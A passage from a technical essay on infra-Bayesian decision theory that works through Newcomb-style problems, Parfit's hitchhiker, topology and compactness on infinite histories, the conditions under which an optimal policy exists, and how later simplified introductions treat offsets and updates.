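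This happens in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box if and only if it expects the agent to one-box on seeing that box full. The best policy is to one-box on seeing it full, which earns the million. But suppose the state encodes a prediction that the agent would two-box on seeing a full box. The second box is then empty, so the agent never gets to show that the prediction was wrong. With losses of 0 for $1 million, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing, the model gives the following results.

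| On seeing the box empty | On seeing the box full | Loss in the problem | Worst case in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | One-box | 0 | 1 |
| One-box | Two-box | 1 | 1 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0 | 0.999 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.999 | 0.999 |

In the model, every optimal policy two-boxes on seeing an empty box, and either choice is optimal on seeing a full one. The agent learns to expect an empty box whatever its policy, and may not get the million.

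The condition that rules this out is called pseudocausality. It requires an optimal policy π* such that any other policy is also optimal if everything that can happen under it is consistent with π*. The full-box problem fails this condition. An agent that would two-box whether the box is full or empty only ever sees it empty, and takes both boxes. An optimal policy could also take both boxes after seeing an empty one, yet the agent that always two-boxes gets $1,000 instead of $1 million.

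Suppose the agent faces a problem repeatedly and discounts losses by a factor γ per episode. If the problem satisfies pseudocausality, a theorem guarantees that, as γ approaches 1, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest loss in the problem, and any family of policies that becomes optimal in the model also becomes optimal in the problem.

The proof bounds how much probability remains after harmful predictions. Suppose the agent follows π* in every episode. Any prediction that raises the agent's loss in an episode above the optimum must lead to a contradiction with some probability, so at most a fraction α < 1 of the probability mass remains. After m such episodes, at most αᵐ remains. Many harmful predictions would therefore leave almost no mass and almost no expected loss, and a few make little difference to an agent that gives nearly equal weight to a long series of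 episodes.

Transparent boxes don't always cause problems. If the predictor instead leaves the second box empty exactly when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it empty, the agent can contradict a wrong prediction that empties the box. The model then finds the best policy in a single episode, which is to one-box on seeing an empty box and two-box on seeing a full one.

A little noise also repairs the full-box version. The predictor now fills the box with probability ε even when it expects the agent to two-box on seeing it full. In a single episode, an agent that one-boxes only on seeing a full box ties with one that always two-boxes, at a loss of about 1 − ε. But if the state makes the same wrong prediction in every episode, the one-boxer has probability ε each time of seeing a full box and, by one-boxing, contradicting the prediction. After n episodes, the average loss from constant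 misprediction is about (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1%, this is 0.37 after 100 episodes, while the agent that always two-boxes still averages 0.99. Over enough episodes, one-boxing on seeing a full box becomes the best policy in the model, as it is in the problem.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure as the full-box problem, with survival in place of the million. Someone is stranded in the desert, and a driver will take them to the city only if the driver predicts they will pay on arrival. Once in the city, the hitchhiker would be better off not paying. A reader who couldn't fit this problem into the update rule asked for help, and Appel answered with a worked calculation.

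Appel began with a direct description of the problem, which assigns a belief about the outcome to each policy. The driver is 99% accurate:

- With a policy of paying, the hitchhiker survives and pays with probability 0.99, and dies with probability 0.01.
- With a policy of refusing, the hitchhiker dies with probability 0.99, and survives without paying with probability 0.01.

Death is worth 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5. The hitchhiker updates on being alive. Since the off-event payoff is 0, the update removes the probability of death and adds nothing to the offset. This leaves a mass of 0.99 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so before any rescaling the two policies are worth

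paying: 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396

refusing: 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.

The hitchhiker pays. Any later shift or rescaling must be the same for both policies, so it cannot change this ranking. Normalising each case separately, as Bayes' rule would, divides the value of paying by 0.99 and the value of refusing by 0.01. This gives 0.4 for paying and 0.5 for refusing, so the hitchhiker would refuse. Normalising removes the difference in mass, which reflects that refusing would probably have prevented the hitchhiker from reaching the city.

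The reader had assumed that, with a perfect driver, refusing became logically impossible on arrival and should therefore count as infinitely good. Appel replied that refusing becomes the pair (0, 0), which stands for a death in the desert, with no chance of being in the city and nothing gained elsewhere. The zero contribution corresponds to the pair (0, 1), which also has a mass of 0 but stands for a contradiction. If the hitchhiker counted the missing probability of death as a payoff of 1, paying would be worth 0.406 and refusing 0.995.

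### Recasting the problem in causal form

The direct description gives the right answer, but it needs a separate belief for every policy. A causal description has states and actions, like the supra-POMDP, and is more likely to lead to a practical algorithm. To recast a problem this way, one builds the predicted policy into the environment and adds an outcome for actions that contradict it. Kosoy and Appel call this outcome Nirvana. Let its payoff be N.

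After the hitchhiker arrives in the city, two environments remain. The one with a prediction of refusal has mass 0.01, and the one with a prediction of payment has mass 0.99. Each policy's score is the lower of its two values.

| | Refusal predicted | Payment predicted | Worst case, N = 100 | Worst case, N = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0.01 × N | 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.01 |
| Refuse | 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 | 0.99 × N | 0.005 | 0.005 |

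With N = 100, the recast problem gives the same values as the direct description. With N = 1, paying still has the highest value, but that value falls from 0.396 to 0.01. Appel regarded this as a sign that the agent was no longer reasoning properly, and warned that small changes to the problem could produce a wrong decision. Suppose the hitchhiker could instead walk to a nearby hut for a guaranteed payoff of 0.1. Waiting for the driver and paying is worth 0.396, but an agent using N = 1 would value it at 0.01 and walk to the hut.

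The recasting fails because a hitchhiker who is predicted to refuse has only a 1% chance of surviving to reach the city and prove the prediction wrong. In Newcomb's original problem, the agent can always contradict a wrong prediction, so N = 1 is enough.

Appel had already turned this trade-off into a precise condition in an earlier essay. Take any distribution over histories that could result from predicting one policy, and suppose the agent follows another. Then compare two numbers:

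- the probability that the agent reaches a point where it contradicts the prediction;
- the total variation distance from this distribution to the nearest one that a correct prediction could produce, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

If the first number is always at least x times the second, and the ordinary payoffs lie between 0 and x, then adding an extra outcome with payoff 1 preserves the value of every policy. For a hitchhiker who intends to pay when the driver expects a refusal, the numbers are 0.01 and 0.99, so x can be at most 1/99. The ordinary payoffs go up to 0.5, so N must be at least 49.5. Appel's value of N = 100 meets this condition, but N = 1 does not.

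If the driver never makes a mistake, the chance of proving a prediction of refusal wrong is 0, and no value of N helps, even an infinite one. The direct description still handles this case. If the driver is 99% accurate, the theorem about repeated episodes offers another solution, since a 1% chance of contradiction adds up over many rides. But the theorem assumes that a hitchhiker who dies in the desert still starts afresh in the next episode.

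## Continuity and compactness on infinite histories

The theorem about repeated episodes concerns an agent whose episodes never end, so each outcome is an infinite history. Masses, offsets and the update rule work there much as they do in the urn. But four facts hold automatically on a finite outcome space, and on infinite histories each of them either fails or needs a proof:

- Every payoff function is continuous. That is, if a sequence of outcomes converges to a limit, the payoffs converge to the payoff at that limit. On a finite space, a sequence can converge only by settling on one outcome.
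- Every event is clopen, meaning both open and closed. No sequence outside the event converges to an outcome inside it, and no sequence inside converges to an outcome outside it. The indicator function, which is 1 on the event and 0 elsewhere, is therefore continuous.
- The set of probability distributions is compact, so every infinite sequence of distributions has a subsequence that converges to a distribution.
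- The usual distances between distributions agree about which sequences converge.

### Distance between histories

Suppose an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations. A history is an infinite sequence of action–observation pairs. If two histories first differ at step t, counting from 0, the distance between them is γᵗ, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, histories that first differ at step 0 are at distance 1, and those that first differ at step 50 are at distance about 0.005. Changing γ changes the distances but not which sequences converge, because a sequence converges when its histories agree with the limit for more and more steps.

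This distance suits an agent that discounts later rewards by the same factor γ. If the rewards r₀, r₁, … lie between 0 and 1, the discounted payoff is

(1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

If the rewards before step t depend only on what happened before step t, two histories that agree until step t have payoffs within γᵗ of each other, so discounted payoffs are continuous.

The space of histories is compact. In any infinite sequence of histories, infinitely many share the same first pair, because only finitely many pairs can come first. Infinitely many of those also share the same second pair, and so on. Picking one history from each successive group, always further along the sequence, gives a convergent subsequence.

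An event such as "the first three observations are 0" is clopen, because it depends only on the first three steps. Conversely, every clopen event depends only on the first n steps, for some n. Otherwise, for each n, there would be a history in the event and another outside it that agree for the first n steps. By compactness, a subsequence of these pairs would converge to a common limit, which would be both inside the event and outside it.

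### A 1 that appears at some unknown time

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits and knows that exactly one of them will be 1, but has no idea when the 1 will come. Let xₙ be the sequence whose only 1 is at step n. For each n, the agent's belief contains the distribution that makes xₙ certain, along with the mixtures of these distributions.

The belief that a single 1 will eventually appear causes no difficulty up to any finite horizon T. There are T + 1 possible prefixes, one for each position the 1 could take and one where it has not yet appeared. But on the full space, the distance from xₙ, the history whose 1 appears at position n, to the all-zero sequence is γⁿ, which shrinks to 0 as n grows. An infradistribution must contain its limit points, so closing the belief set adds the all-zero history, in which the 1 never appears.

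Adding the all-zero history does not change the worst case for a discounted payoff. Suppose the agent can either wait for the 1 and collect γⁿ when it appears, or take 0.1 now. Without the all-zero history, the values γⁿ get arbitrarily close to 0 but never reach it. With it, waiting yields exactly 0 in the worst case. The lower expectation of waiting is 0 in both cases, so the agent takes the 0.1.

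Now suppose waiting has payoff 1 if a 1 ever appears and 0 otherwise. This payoff is 1 at every xₙ and 0 at the all-zero history, so it is not continuous, and the event "a 1 appears" is not clopen. Taking the closure lowers the value of waiting from 1 to 0, so the agent takes the 0.1 instead. Kosoy and Appel avoid the conflict by defining lower expectations only for continuous payoffs, so their theory cannot distinguish an agent that is sure the 1 will come eventually from one that thinks it may never come.

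A known deadline removes the problem. If the 1 must appear by step 100, the worst-case discounted payoff from waiting is γ¹⁰⁰, which approaches 1 as the agent becomes more patient. With no deadline, the worst case is 0 for every γ below 1. A finite model that assumes the 1 appears within its 100-step horizon therefore adds a deadline, and a longer horizon only makes that deadline later.

Kosoy and Appel considered an alternative that gives a lower expectation to every bounded measurable payoff, including the indicator of "a 1 appears". The measures in a belief set would then need only finite additivity. The probabilities of finitely many disjoint events would still add up, but those of infinitely many might not. Such a measure can give probability 0 to the 1 appearing on any particular date and probability 1 to it appearing on some date. Closing the belief set would add measures of this kind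 instead of the all-zero history, so the bare event would keep its value of 1. Appel thought the approach could probably be made to work, but most of measure theory assumes countable additivity, so each proof would need rechecking.

### Policies that differ only in the distant future

One agent always chooses action a, and another chooses a before step T and b from then on. In any environment, the event "the action at step T is b" has probability 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second, so the total variation distance between their distributions over histories is 1, the largest possible.

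In the weak topology, distributions converge when the expected values of all bounded continuous functions converge. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance measures how close two distributions are in this topology. It is the largest difference between their expected values for any function that stays between −1 and 1 and whose values at any two histories differ by no more than the distance between those histories. For the two agents, this distance is exactly γᵀ. With γ = 0.9, it is about 0.35 at T = 10 and 0.005 at T = 50.

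| First difference at step T | Total variation distance | Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.00003 |

As T grows, the second policy converges to the first, and the distributions converge weakly but not in total variation. A theorem that similar policies lead to similar distributions therefore holds in the weak topology but fails in total variation. Compactness also depends on the choice of topology. In total variation, the distributions that make x₀, x₁, x₂, … certain are all at distance 1 from one another, so no subsequence converges.

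Appel preferred the weak topology partly because it suits an agent that cannot assume realizability. Such an agent may have a hypothesis that predicts well for a very long time, and convergence in the weak topology requires only that the length of that time keep growing.

If every model stops after the same fixed number of steps, the same sequences converge under both distances, but the factor by which the distances can differ grows with the number of steps. The smallest distance between two different 50-step histories is 0.9⁴⁹, so total variation can be about 175 times the other distance. For 100 steps, the factor is more than 30,000. Checking convergence in a finite model therefore doesn't show which distance to use in the limit.

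### Total ignorance about a natural number

Total ignorance over a finite set is the credal set of all distributions on it, and a payoff function's lower expectation is its smallest value. The same definition works on infinite histories because they form a compact space, but it fails on the natural numbers, where the sequence 0, 1, 2, … has no convergent subsequence.

Kosoy and Appel rule out such beliefs with a condition called compact almost-support. For every ε > 0, there must be a compact set C of outcomes such that if two payoff functions agree on C and differ by at most d elsewhere, their lower expectations differ by at most εd. For a single probability distribution, this means that C has probability at least 1 − ε.

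On the natural numbers, the compact sets are the finite ones. For any finite set C, a payoff of 1 everywhere differs by at most 1 from a payoff of 1 on C and 0 elsewhere, and the two agree on C. Under total ignorance, their values are 1 and 0. No finite set therefore meets the condition for any ε below 1, so total ignorance fails it.

Weaker forms of ignorance meet this condition. Suppose the agent knows only that the mean waiting time for some event is at most 5 steps. By Markov's inequality, the probability of waiting 500 steps or more is at most 5/500, so for ε = 0.01 we can take C to be the numbers from 0 to 499. This credal set also attains some minima that total ignorance does not. If the payoff is 1/(n + 1), where n is the waiting time, the expected value under total ignorance can be arbitrarily close to 0, but no distribution reaches 0. With a mean of at most 5, the smallest expected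 value is 1/6, which is reached when the wait is certain to be exactly 5 steps.

Total ignorance about an unknown date is not allowed over the natural numbers alone, although every payoff function on them is continuous. Adding a date called "never", as the limit of ever-later dates, makes the set compact. Total ignorance over this enlarged set is an infradistribution with the same form as the closed belief about when the 1 appears. However, a payoff function on the enlarged set is continuous only if its values for late dates approach its value for "never".

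| Outcome space | Is every payoff function continuous? | Is the space compact? |
|---|---|---|
| A finite set | Yes | Yes |
| The natural numbers | Yes | No |
| The natural numbers with "never" | No | Yes |
| Infinite histories | No | Yes |

A compact space on which every payoff function is continuous must be finite. If every payoff function is continuous, no sequence of distinct outcomes converges, which is possible in a compact space only when there are finitely many outcomes.

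### Bounded masses

When the outcome space is compact, some distribution in a credal set minimizes the expected value of any given continuous payoff. This holds because the set is closed inside a compact set of distributions and the expected value varies continuously with the distribution. In a general infradistribution, the masses of the measures can grow without bound, as they do in the single-outcome belief h(t) = √t, so compactness of the outcome space does not guarantee that the minimum is attained.

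For payoffs between 0 and 1, the minimal points of this belief have mass λ ≥ 1/2 and offset 1/(4λ), with one point for each tangent line. At a payoff of 0, the value of each minimal point is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The belief assigns the value 0 to a payoff of 0, but no point in the belief set gives that value.

This can't happen if the masses of the minimal points have an upper bound. Kosoy and Appel proved that, for payoffs between 0 and 1 on a compact space, such a bound exists exactly when all the minimal points lie in a compact set. They made bounded masses part of the definition when they extended payoffs to all bounded values.

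A prior over infinitely many hypotheses can break the bound even if every hypothesis satisfies it. Suppose there is a single outcome and the beliefs are min(2t, 1), min(4t, 1), min(8t, 1) and so on, with prior weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. At a payoff of 1/2ᵏ, the first k beliefs contribute k/2ᵏ to the average and the rest contribute 1/2ᵏ. The mixture's value at a payoff of 1/1024 is therefore 11/1024, and the ratio of value to payoff keeps growing as payoffs get smaller. To keep the mixture's masses bounded, Kosoy and Appel require the prior-weighted average of the hypotheses' largest masses to be finite. Here it is infinite, because each hypothesis contributes 1 to the sum. With weights of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the average is 3.

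### Which observations an agent can update on

The update needs the value of a payoff function that equals f where the observation occurred and g elsewhere. If the event is not clopen, this combined function can jump even when f and g are continuous, and then it has no lower expectation. The restriction to clopen events is mild for an agent that acts and observes step by step, because what it has seen so far is always a finite prefix, which is a clopen event. It cannot update on "a 1 appears at some time", but it only ever observes a 1 at a particular step.

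An uncertain observation causes no trouble if its likelihood is a continuous function of the outcome. Suppose the agent is totally ignorant about when, if ever, the 1 appears, and a distant witness may report that it will appear. If the 1 appears at step n, the witness reports it with probability 0.9ⁿ, and if it never appears, there is no report. This likelihood is continuous because it approaches 0 as n grows and equals 0 at the outcome "never".

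With an off-event payoff of 0, the update fails. Very late dates make the report as improbable as one likes, so in the worst case nothing depends on what the agent does after hearing it. With an off-event payoff of 1, the update gives

h′(f) = the greatest lower bound over n of [0.9ⁿ f(n) + 1 − 0.9ⁿ].

Date n now has mass 0.9ⁿ and offset 1 − 0.9ⁿ, as in the update on "not yellow" when yellow paid 1. The report has ruled out "never", so the remaining outcomes are the natural numbers, which are not compact. The belief still has compact almost-support, because changing payoffs only at dates after n by at most d changes the value by at most 0.9ⁿ⁺¹d. Any bounded payoff function works, even one that doesn't converge as the date increases, because the likelihood shrinks its variation at late dates toward zero.

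Kosoy and Appel's original theory allowed only compact outcome spaces, so updating on this report would have required putting "never" back among the possible outcomes. They later extended the theory to Polish spaces, which include the natural numbers and the real line. A Polish space has a distance under which every sequence converges if its terms eventually all lie arbitrarily close to one another, and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every other point. Removing "never" from the compact set of dates leaves a Polish space, so the updated belief can be defined on exactly the outcomes that the report left possible.

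### When a best policy exists

If an agent can choose among infinitely many policies, there may be no best one. Suppose that pressing a button at step n gives a reward of 1 − 1/(n + 2), with no discounting, and that never pressing it gives 0. Pressing at step 0 gives 1/2, pressing at step 1 gives 2/3, and each further delay increases the reward, so no policy is optimal. As the delay grows, the policies converge to never pressing, which gives 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards for pressing at steps 0 to 3 are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.5832, and they keep falling after that, so the best policy is to press at step 2.

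Discounting guarantees that an optimal policy exists whenever the agent's hypothesis is a fixed set of environments, any of which may be the true one. A deterministic policy assigns an action to each finite history, and two policies are close if they agree on all short histories. The set of policies is compact by the same argument as for histories.

Suppose two policies agree for the first T steps. In any one environment, they produce the same probabilities for everything that happens in those steps, so their expected discounted payoffs differ by at most γᵀ. This bound holds in every environment, so their worst-case values also differ by at most γᵀ. Worst-case value is therefore a continuous function on the compact set of policies, so some policy maximizes it. The argument also covers an ordinary prior over several such hypotheses, because averaging preserves the bound.

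The same bound shows how much a finite horizon can cost. If an agent ignores all rewards from step T onwards, its valuation of every policy is too low by at most γᵀ. A policy that is optimal for the first T steps is then within γᵀ of the best policy overall, whatever it does later. For an error of at most 0.01, 44 steps are enough when γ = 0.9, and 459 when γ = 0.99. (Finding the policy is another matter, since a plan for 44 steps with two possible observations at each step already covers more than 17 trillion situations.)

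When someone predicts the agent's policy, this bound can fail. Suppose Omega offers a box every round, and the agent can take it or skip the round. Omega fills the boxes only if it predicts that the agent will skip at least one round at some time. A full box gives a reward of 1, so skipping round n costs only that round's reward, and the discounted payoff is

1 − (1 − γ)γⁿ.

With γ = 0.9, skipping round 0 yields a payoff of 0.9, skipping round 10 yields 0.965 and skipping round 20 yields 0.988. The agent always does better by postponing the skip, but if it postpones forever, every box is empty and it gets nothing. No optimal policy exists, even though the payoff is discounted and continuous. If the game stops after a known number of rounds, the optimal policy is to skip the last round. But as the number of rounds grows, these policies converge to never skipping, which is the worst policy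 in the infinite game.

Kosoy and Appel exclude such problems by requiring the belief set to depend continuously on the policy, so that a very late change of policy has little effect on what happens now. Under this and their other conditions, they prove that an optimal policy exists even when the environment depends on the agent's policy. A repeated version of Newcomb's problem meets the requirement if Omega fills each box when it predicts one-boxing for the next 100 rounds, but not if Omega fills the boxes only when it predicts one-boxing forever.

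### When finite stages determine the infinite belief

A modeller might hope to specify a belief for every finite horizon and let these determine the belief about infinite histories. Kosoy and Appel proved a theorem of this kind for beliefs that depend on a policy. They call a policy that specifies actions only up to some finite time a policy stub. A belief function assigns a set of a-measures to each full policy and to each stub, and two conditions tie these sets together:

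- Everything in a stub's set comes from full policies that extend it. One cuts their a-measures off at the end of the stub, then takes mixtures and limits.
- A full policy's set contains every a-measure that is allowed at all finite stages, meaning that each truncation of it belongs to the set of the corresponding stub.

If the same bounds on masses and offsets hold for every policy, and late policy changes have little effect on earlier events, then the sets for stubs determine the sets for full policies, and vice versa.

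The second condition forces the belief about when the 1 appears to include the all-zero history. At every finite stage, the 1 may not have appeared yet, so no finite stage rules out the history in which it never appears. An agent that specifies its belief stage by stage therefore cannot express certainty that the 1 will appear unless it also sets a deadline for it.

The version of Newcomb's problem that requires one-boxing forever shows why late changes of policy matter to the theorem. An agent that always one-boxes finds every box full. But after any finite number of rounds, an agent that has only one-boxed might still two-box later, in which case every box would have been empty. Each stub's set therefore contains both full and empty boxes. The full policy's set, if reconstructed from these stubs, would include a history in which the agent one-boxes forever and always finds the box empty.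 In the worst case, one-boxing would then earn nothing and two-boxing $1,000 a round, so the agent would two-box. The difficulty disappears if Omega looks only 100 rounds ahead, because a long enough stub then specifies the part of the policy that determines whether Omega fills a given box.

Another way to build a belief about an infinite sequence is to chain together beliefs about one stage at a time, each of which may depend on what has happened before. Kosoy and Appel proved that if every belief after the first is C-additive, meaning that it assigns every constant payoff its own value, the chain converges to a single belief about the whole sequence. For every n, this limit agrees on the first n stages with the belief built from those stages alone. To find the value it gives a payoff function, one fills in everything after stage n with a fixed continuation, calculates the value over n stages,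 and lets n grow. The result does not depend on the continuation chosen.

For example, suppose each bit has a chance of being 1 between 0.4 and 0.6, whatever came before, and every 1 earns a reward of 1. With discounting at γ = 0.9, the worst case is a chance of 0.4 at every step. After n stages, filling in the tail with zeros gives 0.4(1 − 0.9ⁿ), and filling it in with ones gives 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9ⁿ. These are 0.351 and 0.473 after 20 stages, 0.396 and 0.406 after 44, and both converge to 0.4. The theorem requires a continuous payoff. If the agent knows nothing about any of the bits and the payoff is 1 if a 1 ever appears, a tail of zeros gives 0 at every stage and a tail of ones gives 1, so the finite stages never determine the value.

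Without C-additivity, the chain itself can break down, even if there is only one possible outcome at each stage. Let every stage have the belief min(2t, 1), which an agent can reach by updating. Two stages turn a payoff t into min(4t, 1), and n stages turn it into

min(2ⁿt, 1).

After ten stages, a payoff of 0.001 is worth 1. At every finite n, the rule is an infradistribution with a largest mass of 2ⁿ. In the limit, a payoff of 0 is worth 0 and every positive payoff is worth 1. No belief set can produce this discontinuous rule, so the limit is not an infradistribution.

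Keeping the masses at or below 1 prevents this explosion but does not make the stages agree. Suppose payoffs can exceed 1 and each stage has the belief min(t, t/2 + 1/2). A payoff of 3 then has value 2 after one stage and 1.5 after two, and its value approaches 1 as more stages are added. The limit, min(t, 1), is an infradistribution, but it disagrees with the belief about the first stage alone.

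### The later revision of the topology

Appel later found a mistake in the extension to Polish spaces. The proof that concave functionals correspond to sets of a-measures used the wrong notion of convergence for payoff functions when the outcome space is not compact. The correct notion is strict convergence, which requires payoff functions to converge uniformly on every compact set of outcomes and to stay within a common bound. On a compact space, this is the same as ordinary uniform convergence.

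Two rules for valuing payoff functions on the natural numbers show what can go wrong. The first, total ignorance, assigns a function its greatest lower bound. The second assigns its lower limit, the lowest level to which the payoffs keep returning, so changing the payoffs at finitely many dates has no effect. Both rules are concave and monotone, assign 0 to the constant 0 and 1 to the constant 1, and change by no more than the largest change in the payoffs.

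- The lower limit fails for decreasing payoffs. Let the nth payoff function be 0 up to date n and 1 afterwards. These functions decrease to 0 at every date, but the lower limit is 1 for each of them and 0 for the constant 0. No set of a-measures produces this rule, though a set of finitely additive measures does.
- Total ignorance behaves properly for decreasing payoffs but fails for increasing ones. Let the nth function be 1 up to date n and 0 afterwards. These functions increase to 1 at every date, but each has value 0, while the constant 1 has value 1. A set of a-measures does produce this rule, but the set is too large to be compact.

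Appel proved that continuity for decreasing payoffs is what allows a set of a-measures to represent such a rule, and that adding continuity for increasing payoffs makes the set nearly compact. The two kinds of continuity together are equivalent to continuity under strict convergence, and also to a version of compact almost-support in which the compact set may depend on how large the payoffs are. This last condition, which had looked like a technical patch, thus follows from requiring the rule to be continuous. Infinite histories with finitely many actions and observations form a compact space, so both kinds of continuity hold automatically for rules that never change faster than the payoffs do.

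The revised definition also caps every mass at 1 and no longer requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. This excludes min(2t, 1) but allows min(t, 1/2), the same belief before rescaling. Composing min(t, 1/2) with itself any number of times leaves it unchanged, so the masses do not grow without bound.

Appel also changed the distance between beliefs. The earlier distance compared two beliefs on each payoff function and divided the difference by the largest payoff or by how steeply the payoffs vary, whichever was greater, but never by less than 1. The new one divides by the square of the largest payoff instead of the largest payoff itself. This affects even a single outcome. Let the nth belief be

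hₙ(t) = min(t, t/2 + n).

The valuation hₙ differs from the ordinary valuation t only for payoffs above 2n, so at any fixed payoff the two agree once n is large enough. Under the earlier distance, hₙ stays 1/2 away from t however large n is, because at very large payoffs it gives only about half the value. Under the new distance, the gap is 1/(16n), which shrinks to 0 as n grows. So even with a finite outcome space, which beliefs count as close depends on the choice of distance when payoffs and offsets can grow without limit. If payoffs stay between 0 and 1, every hₙ with n ≥ 1 equals t, and both distances are 0.

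## What published simplified introductions keep and drop

Kosoy and Appel's original posts are hard to read, and others have written shorter accounts since 2021. LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*, the forum's index page on the subject, lists more than half a dozen, along with a job advertisement and a $500 contest for people willing to explain the theory. Kosoy and Appel no longer recommend their posts to beginners. In a note added to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), they warn that the notation is obsolete, although the posts contain some results that appear nowhere else.

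Four writers simplified the theory in different ways. adamShimi's *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (2021) walks through the original posts. Jan Kirchner's *Elementary Infra-Bayesianism* (2022) illustrates the update rule with pictures. David Matolcsi spent three months on the theory and in 2023 published *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, followed by a shorter version, *A very non-technical introduction to infra-Bayesianism*. The most recent is Brittany Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, which began in 2025 with the essay about Bob, Ingrid and Omega's wager.

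| Introduction | Outcome space | Belief object | Offset | Update | Topology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adamShimi | Histories up to a fixed length | General infradistributions | Yes | Explained in words | Treated as a technicality |
| Kirchner | An interval | Two bell curves with masses | Yes, drawn as a density | Worked for g = 0 and g = 1 | A footnote |
| Matolcsi | Infinite histories | Credal sets | No | None | None |
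| Gelb, parts one to four | Infinite histories | Credal sets | No | None | Yes, with proofs |
| Gelb, part five | Infinite histories | Supracontributions | Implicit, as missing probability | None | Yes |

None of the four introductions makes both of the toy model's simplifications throughout. adamShimi shortens the histories but keeps the offsets, while Matolcsi and Gelb keep the histories but drop the offsets. Kirchner makes neither simplification, but he draws a wrong conclusion from his picture of the offset.

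### An offset drawn as probability

Kirchner's example is a phone lost in a dark room. Two bell curves, one at each end of the room, represent two guesses about where the phone is, and a blinking red light is evidence that it is at the right-hand end. He uses the two curves to represent the whole convex set between them. This works because every step of the update turns a mixture of two pairs into the same mixture of their results.

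With g = 0, he moves each curve towards the light and scales it by how well it predicted the light. With g = 1, he reports that the update strongly increases the mass of the curve that predicted the light badly. He concludes that an agent with g = 1 never drops its alternative hypothesis, and that it will discard what it has learned and restart its search at the slightest sign of trouble.

Two places are enough to check this. Under the left guess, the phone is on the left with probability 0.9 and on the right with probability 0.1. Under the right guess, these probabilities are swapped. The agent sees the light with probability 0.1 if the phone is on the left and 0.8 if it is on the right, so the probability of seeing the light was 0.17 under the left guess and 0.73 under the right guess.

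With g = 0, cutting leaves weights of (0.09, 0.08) and (0.01, 0.72), which are then divided by 0.17. With g = 1, the weights after cutting are the same, but the pairs also gain offsets of 0.83 and 0.27. The update then subtracts 0.27 from both offsets and divides all the weights and offsets by 0.73.

| | Left guess | Right guess | The left guess sets the worst case when |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 | Mass 1, offset 0 | Mass 4.29, offset 0 | f(right) > f(left)/8 |
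| g = 1 | Mass 0.23, offset 0.77 | Mass 1, offset 0 | f(right) > 7/8 + f(left)/8 |

With g = 1, the worse predictor loses mass. The ratio of the two masses is 0.17 to 0.73 in both rows, so the off-event payoff does not affect it. The worse predictor, the left guess, also has less influence over decisions when g = 1 than when g = 0. If both payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it sets the worst case on 15/16 of the square of payoff functions when g = 0, but on only 1/16 when g = 1.

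The difference hardly matters for a simple search, because the agent follows the light and looks on the right either way. If finding the phone gives a reward of 1, looking on the right is worth 0.47 with g = 0 and 0.88 with g = 1, while looking on the left is worth 0.06 and 0.01.

Kirchner probably went wrong by drawing the offset as part of a curve. He writes the offset as a quantity ϰ, which he says can be expressed in this form when the measures have densities. If the left guess's offset of 0.77 is added to its weight at each place, the heights become 0.89 and 0.88, against 0.01 and 0.99 for the right guess. The left guess now totals 1.77, so it does look much larger. But the agent counts the offset only once, wherever the phone is, while this drawing counts it once for each place, which means twice here and a hundred times with a hundred places. Each height is still meaningful, because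 it is the value of a bet on that place under that guess, but the area under the heights is not.

The prediction about starting again also fails. Suppose a second, weaker signal slightly favours the left, with probability 0.5 if the phone is on the left and 0.4 if it is on the right. With g = 1 for both updates, the left guess's mass rises only from 0.23 to 0.26. A contrary signal as strong as the first, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.1, returns the agent to its original credal set, but it would also do so with g = 0 or under elementwise conditioning.

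Kirchner's story also gives g the wrong meaning. He sets g = 1 because someone else is asleep in the room, so a mistake about the phone would be terrible. But g is the payoff if the observation did not occur, so g = 1 means everything would have gone perfectly without the light. A disaster in that case would be g = 0, and the penalty for searching the wrong end belongs in f. One reader complained that they couldn't see how g related to any of the distributions. Kirchner agreed that he hadn't made this clear and said a rigorous derivation would have needed too much measure theory.

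### Learning without an update rule

Matolcsi and Gelb can leave out offsets because their agents never revise their beliefs. Each hypothesis is a law, which assigns each policy a credal set over possible histories. The agent chooses a whole policy at the start, and an observation only determines which branch of that policy the agent follows.

Matolcsi's introduction keeps a good deal of learning theory. In his simplest case, an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions, each with its own credal set of observations. The agent plays whichever action has had the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others at longer and longer intervals. An adversary called Murphy knows the policy and picks a distribution from the chosen action's credal set each time. In the long run, Murphy cannot push an action's average loss above its worst-case value. If the best action has a worst-case loss of 0.3,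 the agent will abandon any action whose average stays above 0.3. Its regret therefore goes to zero as it becomes more patient, although it never computes a posterior. Matolcsi also reports a more general theorem of Kosoy's, for laws with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, whatever Murphy does.

Gelb stays with credal sets for "mathematical simplicity" and proves that optimal policies exist. She also proves that if any family of policies can learn a countable class of laws, then so do the policies that do best on average under a prior that gives every law in the class positive probability. Her fourth part covers Markov decision processes in which the agent sees the current state, and each state and action has a credal set over next states. It gives an algorithm for finding an optimal policy over a finite horizon.

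Such planning works without offsets because the credal sets are rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, so the agent can work backwards from the last step. Rectangularity generally fails under a prior over several such laws. The weight each law should receive after an observation may then depend on what the agent would have earned had it observed something else, as it did for the two urns under a prior. Gelb's outline has no part on updating. Its fifth part introduces supracontributions, but uses them to model predictors.

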